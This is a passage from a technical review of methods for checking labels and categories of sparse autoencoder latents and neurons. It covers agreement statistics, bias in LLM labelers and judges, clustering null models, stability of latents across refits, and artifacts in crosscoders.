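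Suppose a random direction is active on 60 percent of the passages written for its own name (the raw score) and 55 percent of those written for another name (the swapped score), while an SAE latent is active on 45 percent and 3 percent. The raw score favors the random direction, even though its name makes almost no difference to how often it is active. The latent's low swapped score shows that it is selective, but a latent that was almost never active would have an equally low one. A name should therefore be scored by the difference between the two, which is 42 points for the latent and 5 for the random direction.

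To avoid the problem, Shen used AUROC to measure how well a unit's activation separated passages written for its own name from those for all the other names. A unit that is equally active on everything scores 0.5. Among the units chosen to predict completion, SAE latents averaged 0.76, neurons 0.68 and random directions 0.71. The SAE latents' advantage was much smaller than in the test with existing passages.

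This AUROC ranks passages by the unit's activation and treats the name as the truth, the reverse of the AUC in the rare-concept example. Oikarinen and colleagues call it inverse AUC, and it fails the Missing Labels test. A unit that responds to every kind of cancer but is named "rectal cancer" could score close to 1 if few of the other names concern cancer. A swapped-name control removes credit for general activity, but the test still needs a metric that penalizes names that are too narrow.

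When testing a category scheme, it matters whether the swapped label comes from the same category or a different one. Suppose, in an invented example, that reasoning latents average 0.85 with their own labels, 0.80 with labels from other reasoning latents, and 0.55 with labels from topic latents. Most of the labels' predictive power would then come from the category rather than the finer wording. If labels from other reasoning latents also scored 0.55, the individual labels could still be accurate, but knowing that a latent belongs to the reasoning category would not help researchers predict when it is active.

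### What a high score leaves open

A low score may mean that the labeler missed a clear pattern or that the unit doesn't have one. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes testing units without labels, for instance by having a judge pick out the one passage in a group that doesn't activate the latent. If judges can do this but the label scores badly, the label is probably at fault. Some latents are easier to describe by their effects on the model's output than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words about reputation, but its label had a detection score of only 0.6.

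High scores are equally poor evidence about a unit's effects on the model's output. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared their interpretability scores with how well their latents could steer the models' writing towards a concept. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings, was 0.30, so the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steered better in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. Among latents chosen for their large effect on the next token, the association disappeared.

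A label's score also can't show that training created the pattern the label describes. For the "rules" latent in the untrained Pythia-6.9B, the label "the word 'rules'" should beat Llama's label about regulations on any of the five metrics that passed. It might reach an IoU close to 1 and score far better than labels swapped in from other latents, even though the network has learned nothing.

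## Agreement between labelers and what it shows

Labelers may put the same description in different categories, even if it is accurate, so researchers often have two of them categorize the same units and report how often they agree. High agreement shows that labelers can apply the rules consistently, but it is easy to mistake for evidence that the categories exist in the model.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

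Raw agreement, the share of units that two labelers put in the same category, is always worth reporting. But it can be high simply because a category is rare, since two people who nearly always answer "no" will nearly always agree. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), people judged whether chatbots explicitly referred to a relationship with the user. They agreed 95.57 percent of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.101, close to the 0 expected by chance. These figures are consistent with raters marking the behavior in about 2.5 percent of cases.

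Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k}$$

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_1k and p_2k are the shares of units that the first and second labelers, respectively, put in category k. Kappa suits two labelers and unordered categories. If the categories form a scale, a weighted version penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

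Krippendorff's alpha, which Joshi and colleagues used to compare seven language models, starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the observed disagreement between labels for the same unit, and D_e is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the labels at random. Alpha can handle any number of labelers, missing labels and ordered scales, so it is usually a better choice for more than two labelers. When two labelers use the categories in the same proportions, alpha is almost identical to kappa in a large sample. *Interpretability from the Ground Up* (2025), a study of automated test scoring, follows a common convention in treating values between 0.667 and 0.8 as acceptable.

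### The same kappa for trained and random networks

In the invented example, suppose two labelers sort the trained network's 1,000 latents and agree on 80 percent of them. If both use the categories in the shares given earlier, chance agreement is

$$0.40^2 + 0.20^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.05^2 + 0.10^2 = 0.275$$

and kappa is (0.80 − 0.275)/(1 − 0.275), or 0.72. The labelers then sort 1,000 latents from a re-randomized network with the average null shares, and agree on 85 percent. Chance agreement is now

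$$0.65^2 + 0.05^2 + 0.10^2 + 0.02^2 + 0.18^2 = 0.468$$

and kappa is again 0.72.

Raw agreement is higher for the random network because so many of its latents really do respond to single tokens. Kappa removes this advantage, but it doesn't distinguish the networks either. Agreement alone therefore doesn't show what the model learned. The evidence about training came from comparing the categories' shares.

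An overall kappa can also hide a category that labelers can't apply. Suppose each labeler puts 50 of the trained network's latents under reasoning, but only 25 of them are the same latents. In the random network, each picks 20 and they have four in common. Treating reasoning as a yes-or-no question gives the last two rows of this table:

| Invented example | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
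|---|---|---|---|
| All categories, trained network | 0.80 | 0.275 | 0.72 |
| All categories, random network | 0.85 | 0.468 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning or not, trained network | 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.47 |
| Reasoning or not, random network | 0.968 | 0.961 | 0.18 |

The labelers agree that 5 percent of the trained network's latents are reasoning latents, but they disagree about which ones. Researchers should therefore report kappa for each category, separately for trained and null units.

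They should also publish the counts, because kappa tends to fall as a category gets rarer. If two labelers each recognized 80 percent of a category's members and wrongly included 2 percent of the other units, with independent errors, their kappa would be 0.52 for a category that made up 5 percent of the units and 0.35 for one that made up 2 percent. Some of the drop from 0.47 to 0.18 could therefore come from rarity.

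Real categories can differ just as much. In *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, by Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026), two people looked for six kinds of synchronized behavior in descriptions of rituals. Their raw agreement was 89 percent and their average kappa was 0.57, but kappa was 0.92 for singing and 0.25 for general movement.

### Agreement in studies of SAE latents

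Few studies of SAE latents report how well human raters agree, but *From Input to Output* (2026) does. It presents an automated system that explains a latent by describing what activates it, what it promotes in the model's output, and how the two are connected. Two researchers rated the system's explanations of 40 latents without seeing each other's ratings or the system's scores. For 92.5 percent of the latents, they agreed on whether the explanation was plausible, with a kappa of 0.83.

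They also chose one of three labels for the connection: the same concept, an understandable shift between concepts, or no coherent connection. They agreed on this label only 70 percent of the time, and kappa was 0.58. With 40 latents, each kappa is uncertain by about 0.2 either way, but the pattern is plausible. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), people also agreed much better on whether a model had solved a riddle than on which of 13 types of error it had made, and a category scheme depends on the second, harder kind of judgment.

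Even the kappa of 0.58 slightly overstates agreement. It implies a chance agreement of about 0.29, but two raters who use three labels in the same proportions have a chance agreement of at least 0.33. The researchers must have used the labels in different proportions, which lowers chance agreement and raises kappa. Alpha pools the raters' labels before calculating chance agreement, so it would have been about 0.55 at most.

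Agreement also depends on which latents are tested. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) sorts latents by their weights and compares the result with a language model's judgment. The model judged 1,000 latents per layer that passed all three of the paper's thresholds and 1,000 that failed all three, with no indication of which were which. Kappa averaged 0.83. Mixing the groups was good practice because it gave the model no reason to treat every latent as meaningful. But the test left out latents that passed only one or two thresholds, which are probably the hardest to judge, so agreement on a random sample would probably be lower.

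Judges may reject latents too rarely even when they have the option. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o rated how coherent latents were and could answer "no clear concept". Their ratings had a correlation of 0.74. They found a concept for all 25 latents from a standard SAE and for 84 percent of those from a much smaller one. Including empty units would have shown how readily the judges find a concept where there is none.

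### Labelers who see the same suggestions

In a study by Mai and colleagues, two experts independently sorted SAE latents into categories, though both could see GPT-4o's suggestions. They agreed on 84.2 percent of the latents (kappa = 0.79), and a third expert settled the disagreements.

Without a blind comparison, nobody can say how much the suggestions contributed, but a simple model gives a range. Suppose each expert accepts a share a of the suggestions without forming an opinion, and that any two independent opinions, including GPT-4o's, agree with probability h. The experts' agreement is then

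$$a^2 + (1 - a^2)\,h$$

The published figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.25. If each expert accepted half the suggestions this way, they would have agreed 79% of the time without suggestions, which is a kappa of about 0.72. If each accepted three quarters, their kappa without suggestions would have been about 0.52. The published kappa of 0.79 is compatible with either.

The experts' agreement also doesn't show that a latent does what its category is named for. Mai and colleagues define "causal reasoning" latents as ones that track causal language and cues about the order of events. Two experts could agree perfectly that a latent fits this definition without any evidence that the model uses the latent to reason.

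People can follow suggestions closely. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers, in which five people tagged each quote from a set of community conversations about health. A majority of the five chose 40 percent of GPT-4's tags when they worked without suggestions, and 81 to 87 percent when they saw those tags as suggestions, depending on the format. All five chose 8 percent of GPT-4's tags without suggestions and 38 percent when the interface highlighted them in advance.

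The suggestions also changed how common the categories appeared to be. A majority of labelers applied the tag "basing decisions on data" to four quotes without suggestions and to 19 with them. Suggestions could inflate a category of latents in the same way, and the higher agreement would make the inflated count look more reliable. Schroeder and colleagues caution that crowdworkers may be easier to influence than experts.

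A smaller study points the other way. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) asked two people to check DeepSeek-V3's labels for the emotions that 40 Polish texts might evoke. The two agreed with each other, and with the model, on 70 to 80 percent of the labels. When the researchers hid the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly (they give no figure), and the work took about 50 percent longer. They went back to showing the labels for the next 160 texts.

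Suggestions can't change much if people would have chosen the same labels anyway. That may have been the case for the Polish texts, whereas Schroeder's crowdworkers started with choices very different from GPT-4's. Researchers can't know in advance which is true of their own labelers, but they can easily find out by hiding the suggestions for a random part of the sample.

### Where people and language models disagree

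A language model can disagree with a person without being wrong. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) repeated text classification tasks from 14 political science papers. Thirteen language models and the three authors independently applied the same written rules to 100 texts per task. Agreement among the three authors ranged from an alpha of −0.02 for emotive rhetoric to 0.87 for negative campaigning. On the seven tasks where they agreed most, their alpha averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest averaged between 0.47 and 0.64 in agreement with them.

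Models and people also had trouble with the same texts. On those seven tasks, the models matched a given person's label 89 percent of the time when the other two agreed with each other, but only 66 percent when those two disagreed. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from ambiguous texts or rules. For one task, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules with clearer definitions and instructions for mixed cases. Agreement among the people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved too. Two weaker models did worse, perhaps because the new rules were more complex.

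Goodall and colleagues are much less optimistic about language models. In their study of rituals, pairs of models had an average kappa of 0.23, compared with 0.57 for people. The people seldom reported a behavior that was absent but missed about half of those present, whereas most models reported too many. The models' average includes some very weak ones, one of which reported the behaviors in nearly every text, and this may explain part of the contrast with Nakamura and colleagues. Still, overreporting is a serious problem when the category is rare.

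Sometimes labelers disagree because they are doing different tasks. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish misunderstandings of the task, ambiguous rules and differences in values as sources of disagreement. They found that some people who were supposed to rate only a chatbot's reply rated the whole conversation. A labeler could make a similar mistake with a latent by naming the subject of the passages instead of explaining what sets the marked tokens apart. If two labelers both made this mistake, they would agree, and the error would go unnoticed.

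### Errors that labelers share

The legal example shows how labelers can agree on a wrong answer. Even if the latent responds to semicolons, two language models given the same twenty contracts will probably both answer "legal text", because the passages themselves are misleading.

When Van der Ben and colleagues changed the model that wrote the descriptions but kept the passages, the intraclass correlation of the detection scores was 0.75 for Pythia-160M and 0.85 for Apertus-8B. It was only 0.18 and 0.07 when they drew new passages. These results are for scores, not categories, but they suggest that two labelers with the same passages may agree better than one labeler with two sets of passages.

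Language models also make similar errors because of what they have in common, which may include training data and methods. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better and measured the average correlation ρ between their errors. They converted this into the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as n real ones:

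$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

For ten judges built from five small models, the correlation between errors (ρ) was 0.21 and the effective number of independent judges was 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91 to 93 percent, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they counted as about 1.4 independent judges.

Using models from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between them. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, compared with 0.40 between three Gemini models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Being from the same company raised that rate by only about two percentage points. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*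 (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge.

Mixing strong and weak models lowers the correlation. Hossain and colleagues raised the effective number to 3.8 by combining six leading models with five small ones. But the small models were right only 66 percent of the time in a choice between two answers, so many of their errors may have been close to random, and random errors are nearly independent without being useful. The majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3 percent of the time, compared with 91.5 percent for all 11 models.

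Larger panels don't eliminate shared errors either. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 judges disagreed with the human answer on 38 items in one dataset, eight in another and four in a third. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item in each. Unusually hard items or mistakes in the human answers could also produce this result. Comparing the judges with one another wouldn't reveal the cause because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains, models that share an error and apply it consistently produce no contradiction to detect.

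### A protocol for measuring agreement

Researchers can reduce these problems by planning the comparison before they label the main sample:

1. Try the rules on a pilot set, clarify them where labelers disagree, and leave the pilot units out of the final count.
2. Mix latents from the trained network and from re-randomized networks with empty and planted units. Present them all in the same format and in random order, and don't tell the labelers where a unit comes from or what the study hopes to find.
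3. Use at least two language models from different families, and have two people label a random part of the sample. No labeler should see another's labels or suggestions.
4. For some of the units, give each labeler a separate draw of passages. If agreement is much lower on these units, the shared passages were responsible for part of it.
5. Calculate agreement from the original labels, before anyone discusses or settles the differences. Report it with counts and margins of error for each category, separately for trained and null units.

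Empty and planted units need their own measures. Kappa is undefined on empty units if both labelers correctly leave every one unclassified, because chance agreement is then 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. A better measure for these units is how often both labelers choose the same named category. Researchers know the right answers for planted units, so they can measure the correlation between the labelers' errors directly.

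Suppose two labelers each assign 3 percent of 1,000 empty units to the reasoning category. If their errors were independent, they would both choose reasoning for about one unit, since 0.03 × 0.03 × 1,000 is 0.9. If they both chose it for 20 units, they would share a bias towards the category, and counting only the latents on which they agree would not remove that bias.

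## Testing whether the groups are separate kinds and survive a refit

Labelers can agree on which latents are reasoning latents even if these shade gradually into topic latents, just as people can agree on who is over six feet tall even though tall people aren't a separate kind of person. Researchers who speak of types of unit usually mean that there is a gap between the types, and that anyone who repeated the analysis would find the same ones. These two claims need different tests, because a group can reappear when the analysis is repeated even if there is no gap between it and the other groups.

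### Why clustering algorithms always find clusters

A common way to look for groups is k-means clustering. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, and each cluster has a center. The algorithm assigns every unit to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its units, and repeats until nothing changes. It returns the requested number of clusters even if the data have no separate groups.

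Researchers often judge the result by its silhouette score. For each unit, this is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where a is the unit's average distance from the other units in its cluster and b is its average distance from the units in the nearest other cluster. The average score is close to 1 for tight clusters that are far apart. A common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.5 as reasonable evidence of structure.

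In an invented example, 1,000 latents are evenly spaced along a scale from 0 (purely about topics) to 1 (purely about reasoning), with no gap. K-means with two clusters splits the scale at 0.5. For a latent at position x in the lower half, the mean distance to its own cluster (a) is x² + (0.5 − x)², and the mean distance to the other cluster (b) is 0.75 − x. The average silhouette score over all the latents is 0.63, which would count as evidence for two kinds under the rule of thumb.

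The score needs a null model, usually a set of artificial units with the same covariance as the real ones but no clusters, drawn from a single bell-shaped cloud. Researchers cluster many such sets in the same way and use a randomization test to compare their scores with the real one. In the example, the null sets would average about 0.55, and the real score of 0.63 would be higher than nearly all of them. But the latents still have no gap between them, so the test has only shown that they don't follow a bell curve. A second null made of evenly spaced units would also score 0.63, and a count of the latents near the cut would show no dip. Researchers who claim separate kinds should therefore beat more than one null without clusters and look for the gap directly.

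### The PAIRS test

Neuroscientists have argued for years about whether the neurons in a brain area come in types. Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014), in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, designed a test that doesn't require choosing a number of clusters. They recorded neurons in the posterior parietal cortex of rats that were making decisions based on sights and sounds. Their test is called PAIRS, for projection angle index of response similarity, and works as follows:

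1. Describe each neuron by a short list of numbers, such as how strongly its activity depends on each feature of the task, and treat the list as a direction in space.
2. Find the angle between each neuron's direction and those of its nearest neighbors.
3. Do the same for random directions that have no clusters.
4. Compare the medians:

$$\text{PAIRS} = \frac{\text{median angle}_{\text{random}} - \text{median angle}_{\text{data}}}{\text{median angle}_{\text{random}}}$$

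If neurons come in types, each neuron should have unusually close neighbors, and the index will be above 0. Raposo and colleagues found no evidence of categories. Task features were distributed across the neurons as if at random. They concluded that a single network can serve different demands at different moments, depending on how the rest of the brain reads its activity.

The random directions must have the same covariance as the data. If 1,000 units point in random directions in three dimensions, half of them will have a neighbor within about 3 degrees. If the units vary in only two of the three dimensions, they lie on a circle, and half will have a neighbor within about 0.12 degrees. Compared with random directions in three dimensions, these units would have a PAIRS index of 0.96, even though they are spread around the circle without clusters. A later version of the test, called elliptical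 PAIRS, avoids this error by matching the covariance, and tests on neural network units should do the same.

Later studies of the brain have reached different conclusions about whether neurons form distinct groups. Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, found distinct groups in the orbitofrontal cortex of rats. They also found that neurons connected to the striatum, a deeper structure, carried mainly a single variable. This is stronger support than a clustering score because researchers can measure a neuron's connections separately from its responses. Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, examined 43 regions of the mouse cortex and found that categories within a region were rare and limited to primary sensory areas.

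### Types in the retina and the visual cortex

The retina is the strongest case for types of neuron defined by what they respond to, but even there the finer divisions are doubtful. In *An information theoretic approach to the functional classification of neurons*, Schneidman, Bialek and Berry proposed a strict criterion. If neurons fall into clear classes, we should be able to predict a neuron's responses almost as well from its class as from knowing which neuron it is.

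Researchers recorded 21 output cells from a salamander's retina while repeating the same 20 seconds of flickering light 100 times. They merged the cells step by step, each time choosing the merger that lost the least information about which cell had produced a response. This recovered the traditional classes: one cell that responded when light came on, one that responded slowly when it went off, and 19 that responded quickly when it went off. The 19 fast cells seemed to fall into at least five subclasses, but these were not sharply distinct.

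Schneidman and colleagues then split each cell's 100 repeats into two halves and clustered the halves as if they were separate cells. Every half's nearest neighbor was the other half of the same cell. The cells within a subclass therefore differed by more than measurement noise, and three spikes were enough on average to tell most pairs apart. Researchers can just as easily split a text collection in half and measure each latent on both halves. If the two measurements of one latent are no more alike than measurements of two different latents, they are too noisy to reveal types even if types exist.

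Researchers have trained neural networks to predict the activity of neurons in the mouse visual cortex from images, then clustered the weights learned for each neuron. Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning to cluster neuronal function* that none of these attempts produced well-separated clusters. The neurons might not form separate types, or the models might not reveal them, so Nellen and colleagues added a term to the training objective that pulls each neuron's weights towards a cluster center. They reasoned that if clear types exist, the added term should improve the model's predictions, the structure of the weights or the consistency of the clusters.

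They measured consistency with the adjusted Rand index, which compares which pairs of neurons two clusterings put in the same cluster. The index is 1 if the clusterings are identical and 0 if they agree no better than chance. With the new term, clusters from different random seeds agreed more, and predictions stayed about as good as before. The method also made clusters more consistent in data from retinas and from primates.

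Better agreement is weak evidence for types, since the new term rewards clustering whether or not the neurons fall into types. A continuum can also produce stable clusters. In the example with latents on a scale from topics to reasoning, if two runs cut the scale at 0.50 and 0.52, they would disagree about only 2 percent of the latents, and the adjusted Rand index would be 0.92. In a toy test, Nellen and colleagues' method correctly separated 2,500 artificial neurons into their two groups. Running it on artificial neurons that vary continuously would show how much consistency the method creates by itself.

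### Groups of neurons compared with random groups

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Casper and colleagues (2021) compared clusters of neurons in artificial networks with random groups. They clustered neurons by the weights that connect them or by the correlations between their activations, then measured how much the network depended on each group and how consistently the group's neurons responded to the same features. Clusters often scored higher on these measures than random groups, even when the clustering used only the weights.

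A category scheme should beat random groups, which are a good baseline for whether a grouping means anything, but beating them doesn't show that its groups are separate. Latents in the upper half of the scale from topics to reasoning resemble one another more than 500 random latents do, and removing them would probably harm reasoning more. These results alone wouldn't justify calling the upper half a separate kind.

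If a labeler sorted latents by reading passages, the measure could be the latents' directions in the dictionary or their effects on the model's output, since the labeler used neither.

### The same SAE with another random seed

Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that recur across separately trained models. A more basic test for latents is to keep the model fixed and retrain only the SAE. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The two SAEs differed only in their initial random weights.

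Latents have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose first had to decide which ones to compare. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs every latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other so that the average cosine similarity is as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder weights. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Random directions in this layer's 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04 in absolute value, so chance can't explain such matches.

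Paulo and Belrose found that only 42 percent of the latents were shared. With nine SAEs, about 35 percent of the latents in a given SAE still had no counterpart in the other eight. The unmatched share fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve leveled off above zero. In a larger SAE with about 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, 30 percent were shared between two seeds.

Shared latents had better detection scores on average, but many unshared ones also scored well, so the unshared latents are not simply noise. One, described as "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", scored 0.865, while its partner in the other SAE responded to fragments of words. Another, described as "Definite articles and other words commonly used in formal and legal language", scored 0.91. Its partner's description mentioned punctuation marks and short connecting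 words, and scored only 0.46. Paulo and Belrose picked these examples for the contrast in their scores, so they don't show what is typical. Still, a catalogue based on the first SAE could include a legal latent that a catalogue based on the second would lack.

The settings of the SAE strongly affect how many latents recur. Larger dictionaries and more active latents per token lowered the share that recurred, and longer training raised it. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, which penalizes the size of their activations, were more stable than TopK SAEs. These effects may explain why earlier studies, which used smaller dictionaries and L1 penalties, found that over 90 percent of latents recurred in GPT-2.

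If a latent has no counterpart in the second SAE, that SAE may still have kept the information but divided the same activations into different directions. SAEs with frozen random directions can reconstruct a good deal of the activations, so two SAEs can both reconstruct them well without having matching latents.

### The same model with a larger dictionary

Enlarging the dictionary changes the latents in more than one way. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. They used a method they call stitching, which adds latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information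 and the added latent duplicates it.

Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues used cosine similarity as a shortcut. They chose it because latents with no close match in the smaller SAE usually lowered the error. They classified a latent in the larger SAE as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller one was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE (43 percent) were novel relative to the 768 in the smaller one. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE had no similar latent.

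Many of the other latents were finer versions of existing ones, like the base64 latents that multiplied as Bricken and colleagues enlarged their dictionary, but some resembled several latents in the smaller SAE at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with colored shapes. A dictionary with six latents could have one for each of three colors and one for each of three shapes, and would need two active latents to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine could have one for each combination of color and shape and would need only one active latent, so training for sparsity favors the combinations.

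This is a problem for a category scheme because the split between categories can change with the size of the dictionary, even though the colors and shapes in the model stay the same. In the small dictionary, half the latents belong under color and half under shape. In the large one, every latent belongs equally to both, so a labeler who has to choose one category could produce almost any split.

To find out whether real latents are combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of a 49,152-latent dictionary. The second SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four to represent each original direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original latent from five candidates 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance.

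The parts explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions. They also come from another SAE, which would return a sparse breakdown of any directions, though the parts of a random direction should not have descriptions that identify it. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and recommend choosing the size that suits the task. Anyone reporting a scheme's shares should therefore state the dictionary size, and preferably also report the shares at half and double that size.

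### The same neuron with other texts

A unit's category can change with the text used to label it, even without retraining. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activated neurons in BERT's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

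Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated this with 25 neurons, 33 random directions and 29 random sets of sentences, using four text collections. Two people looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were random. Both found one in 80 percent of the sets for neurons, 82 percent of the sets for random directions and 14 percent of the random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. The patterns were real in that they were much more common than in random sentences, but they were no more common for neurons than for random directions.

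The main explanation is that each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction will therefore often be neighbors, and will have something in common whatever the direction represents. In another collection, the furthest sentences lie in a different region and have something else in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues also mention that people see patterns that aren't there, and their annotators differed a lot in how many patterns they found.

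Some directions did keep part of their meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. For 0.8 percent of the pairs of neurons and words, the word became steadily more common in all four collections, and for another 0.8 percent it became steadily less common. If the order of the groups were random and independent in each collection, the chance of either would be

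$$2 \times \left(\frac{1}{120}\right)^4 \approx 0.00000001$$

BERT is an old model, but the remedy takes little work and applies to any unit. Researchers can label each unit separately on two or more text collections and report how often its category changes. They should include random directions for comparison, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did.

### Stable shares and unstable members

These results mostly concern individual units, so they don't establish that categories are unstable. A category can lose most of its members in a refit and still make up the same share of the dictionary. It can also cover the same content with different members.

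In an invented example, researchers train five SAEs on the same model with different seeds and label 1,000 random latents from each. The shares of reasoning latents are 3.1, 6.8, 4.4, 7.5 and 3.2 percent. They average 5 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points. Sampling 1,000 latents would by itself produce a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points, so, as with the null networks, a margin of error based on a single SAE would be much too narrow.

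Suppose instead that all five shares fell between 4.5 and 5.5 percent, but only 30 percent of the reasoning latents in one SAE had a counterpart in another. The researchers could report the share with some confidence, but they could not present their list of latents as "the model's reasoning features", because training an SAE with another seed would produce a mostly different list.

Two SAEs can have the same share of reasoning latents even if those latents respond to different content. To test whether the content matches, researchers can mark every passage on which at least one reasoning latent is active in each SAE, measure how much the two sets of passages overlap, and compare this with the overlap for random groups of equally active latents. If reasoning latents from different seeds cover the same passages much more consistently than random groups do, the SAEs have probably divided up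 the same content in different ways. This test requires labeling the whole dictionary, because a random sample of 1,000 latents from a dictionary of 32,768 would contain a given latent's counterpart only 3 percent of the time.

| What changes in a refit | What researchers can still report |
|---|---|
| Members change, share and content stay | The category and its share, but not a list of its latents |
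| Share changes, content stays | The category's content, but not how common it is |
| Content changes, share stays | Neither, since the name now covers something else |

The labeler alone can produce the result in the last row. If it labels 5 percent of all latents "reasoning" regardless of the evidence, the share will stay at 5 percent across seeds, dictionary sizes and text collections. More refits would not reveal this error, but running the labeler on empty units and null networks would.

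### The "chat-only" latents

One published category lost most of its members when researchers changed the penalty used in training. Companies usually turn a language model into a chatbot by training a base model further on conversations, and researchers want to know what this adds. A crosscoder can compare the two models by learning one dictionary for both. Each latent j has a single activation value f_j(x), but two directions, one for each model:

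$$h^{\text{base}} \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{chat}} \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

(Both sums also have a constant offset.) If a latent is useless for reconstructing the base model's activations, its base direction should shrink to nothing. Researchers at Anthropic therefore sorted latents by the lengths, or norms, of the two directions:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

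The value is 1 if the base direction has no length, 0 if the chat direction has none, and 0.5 if they are equally long. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) counted a latent as chat-only if its value was at least 0.9, so that its base direction was at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. In a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, 3,176 of the 73,728 latents qualified. The values formed three distinct peaks, for base-only, shared and chat-only latents, so the chat-only category seemed to pass the test for a gap.

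The gap came from the training objective. This crosscoder had an L1 penalty, which charges each active latent for the lengths of both directions:

$$\text{penalty} = \mu \sum_j f_j(x)\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which this can make a concept that exists in both models look chat-only. They call the first Complete Shrinkage. In a simplified, made-up example, a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and the penalty is 0.8 times the length of each direction. Minimizing the squared error plus the penalty makes each length equal to the concept's strength minus 0.4, or zero if that is negative. The chat direction gets a length of 0.6 and the base direction disappears. The latent then scores 1, the maximum on the scale, although the concept is nearly a third as strong in the base model as in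 the chat model.

In the second, Latent Decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with two latents, one chat-only and one base-only. The penalty is the same as for a single shared latent, because the total length is the same:

$$\mu f\left(\|d^{\text{base}}\| + \|d^{\text{chat}}\|\right) = \mu f\left(\|d^{\text{base}}\| + 0\right) + \mu f\left(0 + \|d^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

The reconstruction is also the same, so training has no reason to prefer the shared latent.

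To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues asked how well a chat-only latent's chat direction could explain the base model. For each latent, they found the multiple β of its contribution that came closest to a given target, and divided the result for the base model by the result for the chat model. They did this with two targets:

- **Error ratio:** the target is what the crosscoder fails to reconstruct without this latent. A high ratio indicates Complete Shrinkage, because the concept is still in the base model's activations but no latent accounts for it.
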